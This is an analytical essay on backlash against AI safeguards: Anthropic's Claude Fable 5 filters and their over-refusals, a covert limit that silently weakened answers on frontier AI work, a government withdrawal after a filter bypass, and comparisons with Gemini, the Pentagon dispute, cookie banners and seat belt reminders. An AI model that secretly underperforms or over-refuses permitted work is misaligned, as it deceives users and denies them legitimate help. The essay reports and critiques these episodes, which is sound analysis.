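In early tests of the cybersecurity filter, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behavior, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress toward one in a brief trial. Anthropic said it was probably impossible to rule out such jailbreaks completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and expensive to find.

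### Who ran into the filters

In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. The rate for a particular user could be very different from this average, because the filters depended on the subject matter.

Independent tests found that the restrictions affected some tasks much more than others. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 an overall score of 75.14% when Opus 4.8 answered the requests that Fable 5 refused, and 74.92% when those refusals counted as failures. On a set of graduate-level science questions, counting refusals as failures cut the score from 93.18% to 55.56%, so the filters must have flagged more than a third of those questions.

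With Opus 4.8 as its fallback, Fable 5 still came second on the science questions in those results. The fallback helped less on a test of longer and harder tasks, where Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself but only 17.6% of those its safeguards diverted. The diverted tasks may have been harder, though Opus 4.8 passed only 15.8% when working alone on the test.

Security professionals complained that the filters blocked routine defensive work. One told SecurityBrief that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly listed software flaw, triggered the fallback far more often than Anthropic's "false-positive rate" of roughly 5% suggested. That figure was the share of all sessions with any fallback, justified or not, rather than a false-positive rate. A security team's share would naturally be well above the average.

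Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* that the biology filter had become a running joke. Some users also said their sessions had stopped mid-task. Even the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy" while praising the model. People found the visible filters irritating and sometimes absurd, but few accused Anthropic of acting in bad faith because of them.

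### The hidden limit

In its announcement of Fable 5, Anthropic listed the subjects that its classifiers covered and promised to tell users about every fallback. It disclosed a further restriction only in the system card. This restriction applied to "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models. Anthropic's examples were the systems used for the first and largest stage of training, the infrastructure for training across many computers, and the design of AI chips.

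Fable 5 would still answer these requests, but less well than it could. The software developer Willison (2026) quoted the original wording on his blog. Anthropic could change the user's prompt, steer the model by adjusting its internal activity, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic would not tell the user. It expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

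The company said it restricted the model to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but the developers it worried about most were also the most willing to ignore the terms.

Anthropic later gave its reasons for the secrecy, which Willison also reproduced. People can probe a visible safeguard by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, and making the safeguard robust enough to withstand this takes time. If people can't tell when a safeguard has caught them, it can cover a much narrower set of requests. The company could therefore release Fable 5 quickly and still have very few false positives.

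Judged only by how little it would irritate users, this was a good design. It affected very few people, and most of them would never have noticed. It also resembled the vague partial answers that users preferred to open refusals in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues. But those participants did not know the chatbot was withholding information, whereas Anthropic had published its plan.

Once people knew about the limit, it also burdened researchers whose requests it never affected. Someone who got a poor answer about training a model could not tell whether Fable 5 had made an ordinary mistake or the limit had deliberately weakened the answer. Safety researchers had the same doubt, because they train and modify models too. Users also could not report false positives, which would have made it harder for Anthropic to correct the filter.

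### The charge of "secret sabotage"

The backlash began within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that it came from AI safety experts who usually agreed with Anthropic as well as from the company's established critics.

Many of them objected to the deception. Elie Bakouch of Prime Intellect, an AI startup, accused Anthropic of "lying to the user", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback*. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models that anyone can download and modify, wrote in Interconnects that an AI model that becomes less intelligent without his knowledge is "categorically misaligned". He also asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier for AI research, as it had for biology. He thought a consistent policy would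 have been much easier to support.

Other critics pointed out that Anthropic stood to gain from the limit. The company had confidentially filed for a public share offering just over a week before the release. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's, so AI would continue to advance with more of the power in one company's hands.

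The argument most relevant to spillover came from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, who wrote that this "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the claim that AI safety was hype "to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". If a company says that safety requires a rule that holds back its rivals, and hides how the rule works, it gives people who already suspected its motives an example to cite. They may then dismiss its warnings about biological weapons too, even if those are well founded.

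There is some evidence that Anthropic was sincere. It disclosed the policy itself, though not prominently. Five days before the release, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, the company published an essay arguing that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. But it also said that it would not pause alone, so Howard's objection still applies. The limit itself was poor evidence of good intentions, because a company that feared what its rivals might build could adopt exactly the same limit as one that only wanted to beat them.

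Secrecy and self-interest seem to have angered people more than inconvenience did. The visible filters interrupted harmless work far more often than the hidden limit did, yet Lambert thought Anthropic was entitled to impose them. Another new rule let Anthropic keep all data sent to Fable 5 for 30 days, including data from business customers that it had previously agreed not to store. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* found it remarkable that this rule was less controversial than the hidden limit, which affected almost none of those customers.

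This comparison has a weakness, because the hidden limit was aimed at the people best able to start a public row. AI researchers have large followings on social media, and journalists who cover AI read what they post. A hospital laboratory that could not use Fable 5 may have been just as angry without anyone hearing about it. Some critics also treated the two grievances as one. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to help lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, mocked the model for refusing to help with cancer and for becoming "a bit dumb" when asked about AI for Alzheimer's disease. Developers had also complained earlier in the year that Anthropic had quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, for the worse, so some of them distrusted the company before Fable 5 came out.

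### The apology and its price

On June 10, the day after the release, Anthropic apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". The next day it revised the system card. Requests about frontier AI development would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like those about biology and cybersecurity.

Anthropic kept the restriction but made it visible, warning that a visible safeguard would have to "cast a wider net" and would wrongly flag more requests. The change therefore made Fable 5 more irritating to use, but it met the critics' main demand. If friction had been their chief grievance, the change should have made them angrier. This is not a clean test, because Anthropic also apologized, and two days later the government's order gave people another subject to argue about.

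Willison welcomed the notices but still wanted Anthropic to stop restricting AI research entirely. Lambert credited the company with moving quickly but said it had not fully restored trust.

### Why the government stopped the model

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers late on Friday, June 12 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Commerce Department had used export controls to bar foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, so it cut off Americans too.

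The order came two days after the apology. The government acted because it had learned of a way around Fable 5's filters, and nobody involved has linked the order to complaints that the filters were too strict. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

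A senior official told Fox Business (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*) that Anthropic had been reckless in its response to the report. According to the administration, the company brushed off the first warnings. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the government had given the company no details and had only asked it to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

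The two sides also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only routine defensive work. In its tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

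Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the bypass, but its claim about the other models is specific enough for outsiders to check. The company also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing center had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. The bypass was probably minor, and the official's complaints about lost trust suggest that the company's behavior mattered as much as the flaw. Still, the Center for AI Safety fairly argued in the government's defense that Anthropic itself had decided the model was too dangerous to release without safeguards, so it had little reason to be surprised that officials were alarmed when someone got around them.

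To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. The company warned that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30, and users got Fable 5 back on July 1. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners at first. This request is further evidence that officials wanted tighter safeguards.

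Fable 5's users lost the whole model for nearly three weeks because the government thought it had too little protection. This harmed them far more than any false positive had. The order also shows why a company might choose a large safety margin even when its customers hate it. The company may lose some sales if a filter annoys biologists, but officials can take the product off the market overnight if they consider the filter too weak.

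### Loosening the filters

In early August, about two months after the release, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked internal and external experts to comment on the rules. It then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

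That figure shows how crude the first filter was. Unless the new filter misses many dangerous requests, most of the biology questions that the first one diverted in June were ones Anthropic was now willing to let Fable 5 answer, such as what a lab result means or what might be causing a symptom. The new filter still diverted questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, so patients and students gained much more from the change than working biologists.

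Anthropic then loosened the cybersecurity restrictions with version 5.1 on September 1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, it told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. MacRumors (2026) described this as a drop in false positives, as did Anthropic elsewhere in its announcement. But part of the drop came from a rule change rather than a more accurate classifier. Anthropic now allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them.

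Most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the government forced the model's withdrawal over that bypass, Anthropic was offering much of the same ability to everyone. This supports Anthropic's argument that the bypass was minor. It also shows how much a false-positive rate depends on which requests a company decides to prohibit. Blocking a request to find a flaw in one's own software was correct under the June rules but would have been a false positive under the September ones.

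Outside testers and Anthropic's staff found no critical jailbreak in the new cybersecurity safeguards. These tests measure how well the filters withstand deliberate attack, not how many harmful requests the looser filters let through in everyday use, so it is unknown how much the changes reduced safety.

Anthropic has been setting up trusted access, which gives vetted users fewer restrictions, for people whose work the filters still block. By September its Cyber Verification Program gave security professionals less restricted versions of some weaker Claude models, and Anthropic had promised them access to Mythos models soon. A similar program for the life sciences, developed with the US government, had enrolled its first participants but was not yet open to most scientists. In June Anthropic had said some biomedical researchers would get access within weeks. Mythos 5.1 was available only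 to organizations in the United States, so biologists in other countries had to keep using weaker models.

It is hard to say how much of the loosening was due to complaints. Anthropic had already promised on the day of the release to narrow the filters, and it told Axios that it had deliberately started out cautious (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Complaints may still have sped up the change and helped Anthropic find mistakes. The apology over the hidden limit is different, because nothing suggests that Anthropic would have told users about those interventions without the outcry.

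### What the backlash cost

The backlash did not remove any of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. Anthropic kept the limit on frontier AI development but made it visible and broader, and it kept the biology and cybersecurity filters until it had replacements ready. This was a milder outcome than that of the seat belt interlock, which Congress banned. A company can retrain a classifier in weeks, and Anthropic did not need to persuade a legislature.

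The damage to trust is harder to measure, because the evidence is mainly what prominent people wrote in the first few days, when they were angriest. The policy discredited Anthropic with some people who had been sympathetic to its concerns about safety, but these early statements can't show how many still felt that way by the autumn. Stratechery's criticism may have been the most lasting, because an apology could not answer it. It argued that Anthropic had shown it was able and willing to alter its models silently to get the policies it wanted. Critics had feared exactly this kind of interference only months earlier, during the company's dispute with the Department of War over how the military could use Claude.

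Lambert described another possible drawback of the policy. He wrote that it had united his colleagues in wanting to build open models that people can trust, modify and control. If he is right, a rule meant to slow the spread of powerful AI gave some talented people another reason to spread it, in a form whose safeguards users can remove. But Lambert and his colleagues were building open models well before June, and American companies were adopting them for other reasons, including price. The backlash may have added to the group's motivation without changing what it built.

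### Revenue and the share sale

Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that the interventions were part of the reason his users were looking for alternatives to Claude. His business benefits when people use several models, and his users are not typical of Anthropic's customers, since they presumably came to him because they wanted a choice of models.

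Anthropic's total sales show no sign that customers left in large numbers. Revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026). Revenue grew about 47% from the second quarter to the third, compared with about 144% from the first to the second. These rates imply that revenue rose by roughly $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, so growth also slowed in dollars.

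Neither that slowdown nor the overall growth shows whether the filters did harm. Fable 5 was only one of the models Anthropic sold. The government's order kept it off the market for the last part of June, which probably lowered second-quarter revenue and made third-quarter growth look better than it was. Anthropic reduced one of its main charges for Fable on September 1, and OpenAI was competing with new models. Computing power was also scarce. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it limited how long subscribers could use the model without paying extra because it was unsure it would have enough capacity. When demand exceeds supply, a company can lose frustrated customers without losing revenue, because it can sell the same computing power to someone else.

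The share sale on November 19 is even weaker evidence. Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each, the largest initial public offering on record, and the price rose 17% on the first day, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). The price fell below $83 within a week, as Terrats (2026) noted in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, and by December 4 it was about 45% above that level. Investors were betting on many years of future profits and on demand for AI in general, and the price moved too much in those two weeks to be a precise measure. Anthropic had also apologized in June and loosened its filters in August and September, so the price cannot show what leaving the filters unchanged would have cost the company.

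## Whether backlash has weakened AI safety policy

Anthropic lost some trust over the complaints about Claude Fable 5 but did not remove its safeguards. Governments could weaken safeguards more widely, because their rules apply to every AI company. In 2025, American politicians cited irritating AI products when they attacked "woke" AI and "censorship", but the most important of these politicians had taken that position before the best-known example existed. In 2026, the same US administration asked AI companies for more safety checks. In the European Union, cookie banners became a common example of annoying regulation, but they had little to do with the EU's decision to postpone the strictest duties in its AI Act.

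### Google's images of people

In February 2024 Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot, and within three weeks it had to stop the tool from making pictures of people. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" because the tool had misrepresented the race of historical figures.

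Google had tuned the generator to avoid violent or sexual images and pictures of real people, and to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, someone walking a dog. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a Google executive, blames the failure on two mistakes. First, the tuning made no exception for requests where variety was plainly wrong, such as historical scenes. Second, the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless prompts.

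The refusals were ordinary over-refusal. The historical errors came from an attempt to prevent stereotyped pictures and had nothing to do with weapons or hacking. But Google had added all of this tuning to prevent offense or harm, so the episode made it easier to portray AI safeguards in general as political.

Public annoyance clearly caused Google to withdraw the feature, but it had much less effect on government policy. In December 2023, two months before the Gemini images, Donald Trump had already promised at a campaign event in Iowa to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI and to ban the use of AI to censor Americans.

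### "Censorship" and the "woke AI" order

Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. This weakened safety policy, because the order had required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. Trump had promised to revoke the order before the Gemini images appeared, so they cannot have inspired the promise, although they may have made it more popular.

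In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025) quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave no example of censorship by the institute, and the institute had no part in designing how Gemini generated pictures.

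Most of the center's work stayed the same when the word "safety" was removed from its name. It was to keep testing AI systems for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to look for hidden backdoors. Companies would still take part voluntarily. FedScoop judged that the center's primary role was "more or less the same". A year later, its researchers were examining the safeguards on Fable 5.

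The Gemini episode's influence is clearest in an executive order of July 23, 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's first example is an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. It also mentions a model that would not celebrate the achievements of white people, and another that put avoiding "misgendering" ahead of preventing a nuclear apocalypse. At the signing, Trump said Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models (Michigan Public, *Trump's new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*, 2025).

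The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. A model must be truthful, which includes prioritizing historical accuracy, and it must be ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the neutrality rule partly by disclosing the instructions it gives the model. If it breaks the contract and doesn't fix the problem, it may have to pay for the removal of its product.

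These rules don't affect most safeguards against dangerous uses. They cover only federal purchases, and the order says the government should hesitate to regulate how AI works in the private market. None of its examples involves a chatbot refusing to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. The Gemini images probably influenced what the order says, since historical accuracy would otherwise be an odd priority for a rule about buying software. But the administration was hostile to diversity programs well beyond AI, and would very likely have issued some order of this kind anyway.

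### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In January 2026 the Pentagon widened the attack on "woke" AI to include limits on military use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's new AI strategy banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" and called for every AI contract to allow "any lawful use", according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). In the strategy, Hegseth also demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

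Complaints about a model's inaccurate output are separate from complaints about limits on its use. A model that draws Vikings inaccurately has been badly tuned, whereas a contract that prohibits certain uses may not affect the model's answers. Hegseth combined the two complaints in a speech that Lopez quotes in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. He said that the days of "equitable AI" were over, and that the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

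Past irritation with Google's Gemini did not stop the Pentagon from buying it. A version of Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI website for staff.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on the use of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its contractual bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive argued that current AI was too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that surveillance law had not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life.

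The military had little reason to find Claude itself irritating. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the dispute, states that agencies had used Claude since 2024 and that, outside the contract talks, Anthropic had heard only praise from its government customers about the model's performance. It also states that Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude and that the national security version had no filter that could block a request, so the two limits existed only as written terms.

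The government's lawyers did find one real case of annoying over-refusal, but it did not cause the dispute. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the court found no evidence that the agency was unhappy with the result. The lawyers still cited the incident repeatedly in a case about weapons and surveillance.

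On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had never applied to an American company, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump called it a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced that military contractors could not do any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work.

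The courts disagree about why the government did this. In August Judge Rita Lin, who wrote the California ruling, found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them in public. She noted that the Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo dated after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, the memo's author emailed the company about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here".

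In September a federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite conclusion about a parallel designation under a different law. It held, by two votes to one, that the Pentagon had acted reasonably after Anthropic refused to lift its limits, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations. They feared false positives in the setting where these are most dangerous, and training could in principle make a model refuse at the wrong moment. But the evidence in the California case was that Anthropic could not shut down or alter a model once the military had installed it, and the government had stopped relying on the claim that it could.

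Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

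By either court's account, officials were angry that a company had set limits on the military or had criticized them for objecting. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) quotes an April order in which the appeals court named Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. A better-designed safeguard could hardly have avoided this conflict, since the two limits already imposed almost no friction and only their removal would have satisfied Hegseth.

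The dispute weakened protection. Anthropic kept its limits, but they cover fewer military uses as the Pentagon replaces Claude. The Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of that switch by June 2026, according to MeriTalk, and Lin's ruling does not require it to resume using Claude. The demand for "any lawful use" also applies to every other supplier. Defense One notes that the strategy did not explicitly cancel the Pentagon's older preference for "meaningful human control" over weapons, so some protection may remain.

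It is unclear how much the two limits had prevented. Amodei said that, as far as Anthropic knew, the limits had never held up the military's use of Claude. That may mean nobody had yet wanted to do the prohibited things. If so, the main loss is a restraint on future uses.

### The government asks for more safety

The administration was working with Anthropic on security while fighting the company in court. Anthropic briefed senior officials on Claude Mythos Preview before releasing the model to outside organizations in April, and news reports cited in Lin's ruling indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it. Officials evidently saw the value of restricting access to a model with dangerous hacking skills even while they attacked its maker as "woke".

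In June an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this order, the forced withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6 together work like a licensing system, although the order states that it does not create one.

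A wider agreement followed in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies and set deadlines (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, and internal-control standards and board reviews have deadlines in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The White House was now using the word "safety" to describe what it wanted from AI companies, eighteen months after Lutnick removed it from an agency's name.

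The accord's obvious weaknesses are that it is voluntary and that its auditors have no record to judge yet. The United States has not restored the general legal duty to report safety tests that Trump abolished in January 2025. But a government that can delay or withdraw a model may have more influence over companies in practice than Biden's reporting rule gave it, though this influence depends on officials' discretion and could end as quickly as it began.

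The change most likely happened because AI models became much better at finding and exploiting security flaws. A fall in irritation cannot explain it, because all of the companies were still annoying their users. The backlash against "woke" AI was compatible with strict safeguards against hacking and weapons, because most of its supporters had never objected to those.

### Cookie banners

In Europe, the usual example of an irritating digital safeguard is the cookie banner. Cookies are small files that a website stores on a visitor's device, often so that advertisers can recognize the same person on other sites. The EU's ePrivacy Directive, amended in 2009, requires a site to get consent before storing or reading cookies for purposes such as advertising. Cookies that are strictly necessary for a service the visitor has asked for, such as a shopping basket, are exempt.

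The General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, set a stricter standard for consent, which must be informed, specific and freely given. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box does not count as consent.

Neither law requires a banner, and a site that doesn't track its visitors can do without one. Much of the irritation therefore comes from companies that want to keep tracking people and design their banners to wear down resistance. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 680 popular British websites that used one of the five leading banner systems and found that only 11.8% met minimal legal requirements. In an experiment with 40 people, moving the refusal button off the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. The sample was small, but an effect that large gives companies a strong motive to make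 refusing tedious.

The banners are also a poor guide to what people want. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different designs on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website. The notice's position and the way it presented the choices strongly affected what people did. The researchers estimated that fewer than 0.1% of visitors would accept third-party cookies if tracking were off by default. If people click "accept" mainly to get rid of a box, the safeguard irritates them without protecting them much.

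The burden on each person is small. Legiscope, which sells privacy software, estimated that Europeans spend 575 million hours a year on cookie banners. It assumed that each internet user sees about 1,020 banners a year and spends five seconds on each, or roughly an hour and 25 minutes per person. The five seconds is a guess, and many people click faster.

Despite this annoyance, the consent rule lasted well over a decade without repeal. People could dismiss each banner in seconds, and many blamed the website or had given up reading the notices. The irritation also did not stop the EU from adopting more digital rules, including the AI Act in 2024.

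In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the rules in its Digital Omnibus package. The proposal would let people set their preferences once, for example in a browser, and would require websites to respect them. Some low-risk uses, such as counting a site's own visitors, would not need consent. Sites would also have to let people refuse with a single click and wait six months before asking the same person again.

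Here irritation plainly did help cause the reform, since the Commission presented a reduction in banners as one of its main benefits. Privacy groups objected to other parts of the package, which would have narrowed the definition of personal data and made it easier to train AI on such data. These changes would help companies more than annoyed web users. The popular promise of fewer banners could therefore have made it easier to win support for a broader loosening of privacy law, though the Commission also openly sought that loosening for economic reasons.

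### Why the EU postponed part of the AI Act

The same package contained a separate proposal to delay the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems used to choose job applicants, grade students or decide who gets a loan, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep records and allow for human oversight.

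| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products already under safety law | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 | 12 months |

According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have begun.

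The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Act states its duties in general terms, and standards translate them into specific tests and procedures. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to finish the standards by April 2025, but they fell far behind. Without the standards, companies would have had to guess what regulators would accept, which would have been hardest for small companies. The Commission first proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, and by the new dates at the latest, which suggests that its stated reason was genuine.

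The Commission was also under pressure to relax or delay its rules. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 large European companies asked for a two-year delay, and in September Draghi called for a pause in the high-risk rules. The Trump administration was also pressing the EU to relax its digital rules. The late standards could explain a delay on their own, but the lobbying probably made the Commission more willing to grant one. The standards were already late in July, when the Commission publicly rejected the companies' request, yet four months later it proposed a delay of its own.

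Irritation with the AI Act's high-risk duties cannot have caused their delay the way irritation with the interlock caused its repeal, because the duties had not yet taken effect. The companies that complained were expecting future costs, and most Europeans had probably never heard of the rules. Cookie banners may have contributed indirectly by giving critics a familiar example of European regulation gone wrong, but the case for postponing the AI Act would have been nearly as strong without the banners.

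Postponement is also milder than repeal, because the high-risk duties remain in the law, although another delay is possible if the standards are late again. The amendment added a new safeguard, a ban on AI apps that make fake nude images of real people, which began to apply on December 2, 2026. The ban responded to public anger about what AI could do rather than about restrictions on it.

### What the public wants

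Anger at AI and anger at its safeguards push policy in opposite directions. People who fear losing their jobs to AI or hate the spread of fake images are likely to want more rules, while people whose chatbot refuses a harmless question may want fewer. The same person can feel both kinds of anger, so a poll showing that people dislike AI is not evidence that they dislike AI safety measures.

Surveys that ask directly about regulation have found much more support for strengthening it than for weakening it. In August 2024 the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 American adults whether they worried more that the government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. 58% said not far enough, and 21% said too far. In the spring of 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and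 data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible, even with fewer rules. 80% chose keeping the rules, and 9% chose faster development.

The Gallup wording probably raised support for the rules, because few people will say they oppose safety or data security. Pew's question is more balanced and produced a smaller but still clear majority. In Europe, a Eurobarometer survey of about 26,000 people in spring 2024 found that 84% thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. This is a weaker test of support for regulation, since people can favor "careful management" without wanting a new law.

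All three surveys predate the 2026 arguments over Fable 5 and the Pentagon. Defense One wrote in January 2026 that trust in AI was collapsing across the American political spectrum, but that loss of trust would probably increase demand for regulation rather than reduce it. The surveys also asked about rules in general, not about filters that interrupt people's work. And a small, committed lobby prevailed against helmet laws in several states despite majority support for them.

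So far, though, the most lopsided vote in Congress on AI regulation went against deregulation. In 2025 some Republicans tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. State officials from both parties objected, as did child safety groups and musicians who feared losing protection against AI imitations. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

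## Designing safeguards that people will tolerate

People who want strong safety rules may still disable a safeguard that keeps interrupting them. Designers can make it less irritating by increasing the pressure in steps, cutting false alarms, asking fewer questions, dropping trivial rules or exempting people they trust. The best evidence on whether safeguards still protect people after these changes comes from cars, because researchers can count how many owners leave a device on and how many change their behavior.

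### Belt reminders that persist

Sweden's road authority began developing a better seat belt reminder in 1995 with researchers, insurers and carmakers. Swedish research suggested that a reminder might be enough. Only 2.5% of people who went unbelted opposed belts, according to *Seat Belt Reminders*, a page from Sweden's transport agency, Trafikverket. *Intelligent Seat Belt Reminders* (Lie, Krafft and colleagues, 2008) cites a Swedish study that put the share at about 1%. People most often went unbelted because they had forgotten or were making a short trip.

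The designers also learned from the American interlock, which treated parking a car the same as driving it. Their reminder started only after the car reached a certain speed or traveled for a certain time or distance, according to the Transportation Research Board. The European Commission says that in 2002 a group of European experts recommended that reminders combine light and sound, intensify in steps and never affect how the car drives.

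Ford introduced the first American version on some of its 2000 models. If the driver ignored the old eight-second chime, the car stayed quiet for about a minute. Then, if it was moving faster than 3 mph, it chimed and flashed for 6 seconds, paused for 30, and repeated this for up to five minutes. Owners could turn the reminder off permanently by following instructions in the manual. In a telephone survey for Ford, eight in ten owners who had the reminder said they would buy another car with one. Ford had an interest in that result, but it is still far from the hostility people showed toward the interlock.

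Lie and colleagues sent an observer to 11 cities in seven European countries to record whether the drivers of 10,237 cars wore seat belts. In cars with a reminder that lasted at least 90 seconds, 97.5% of drivers wore them, compared with 85.8% in similar cars without one. The gap was largest in Brussels, where the figures were 92.6% and 69.6%. If the two groups of drivers were otherwise alike, about four in five of those who would have gone unbelted buckled up because of the reminder. But the researchers did not adjust for the drivers' age or sex, and careful drivers may have been more likely to buy cars with reminders.

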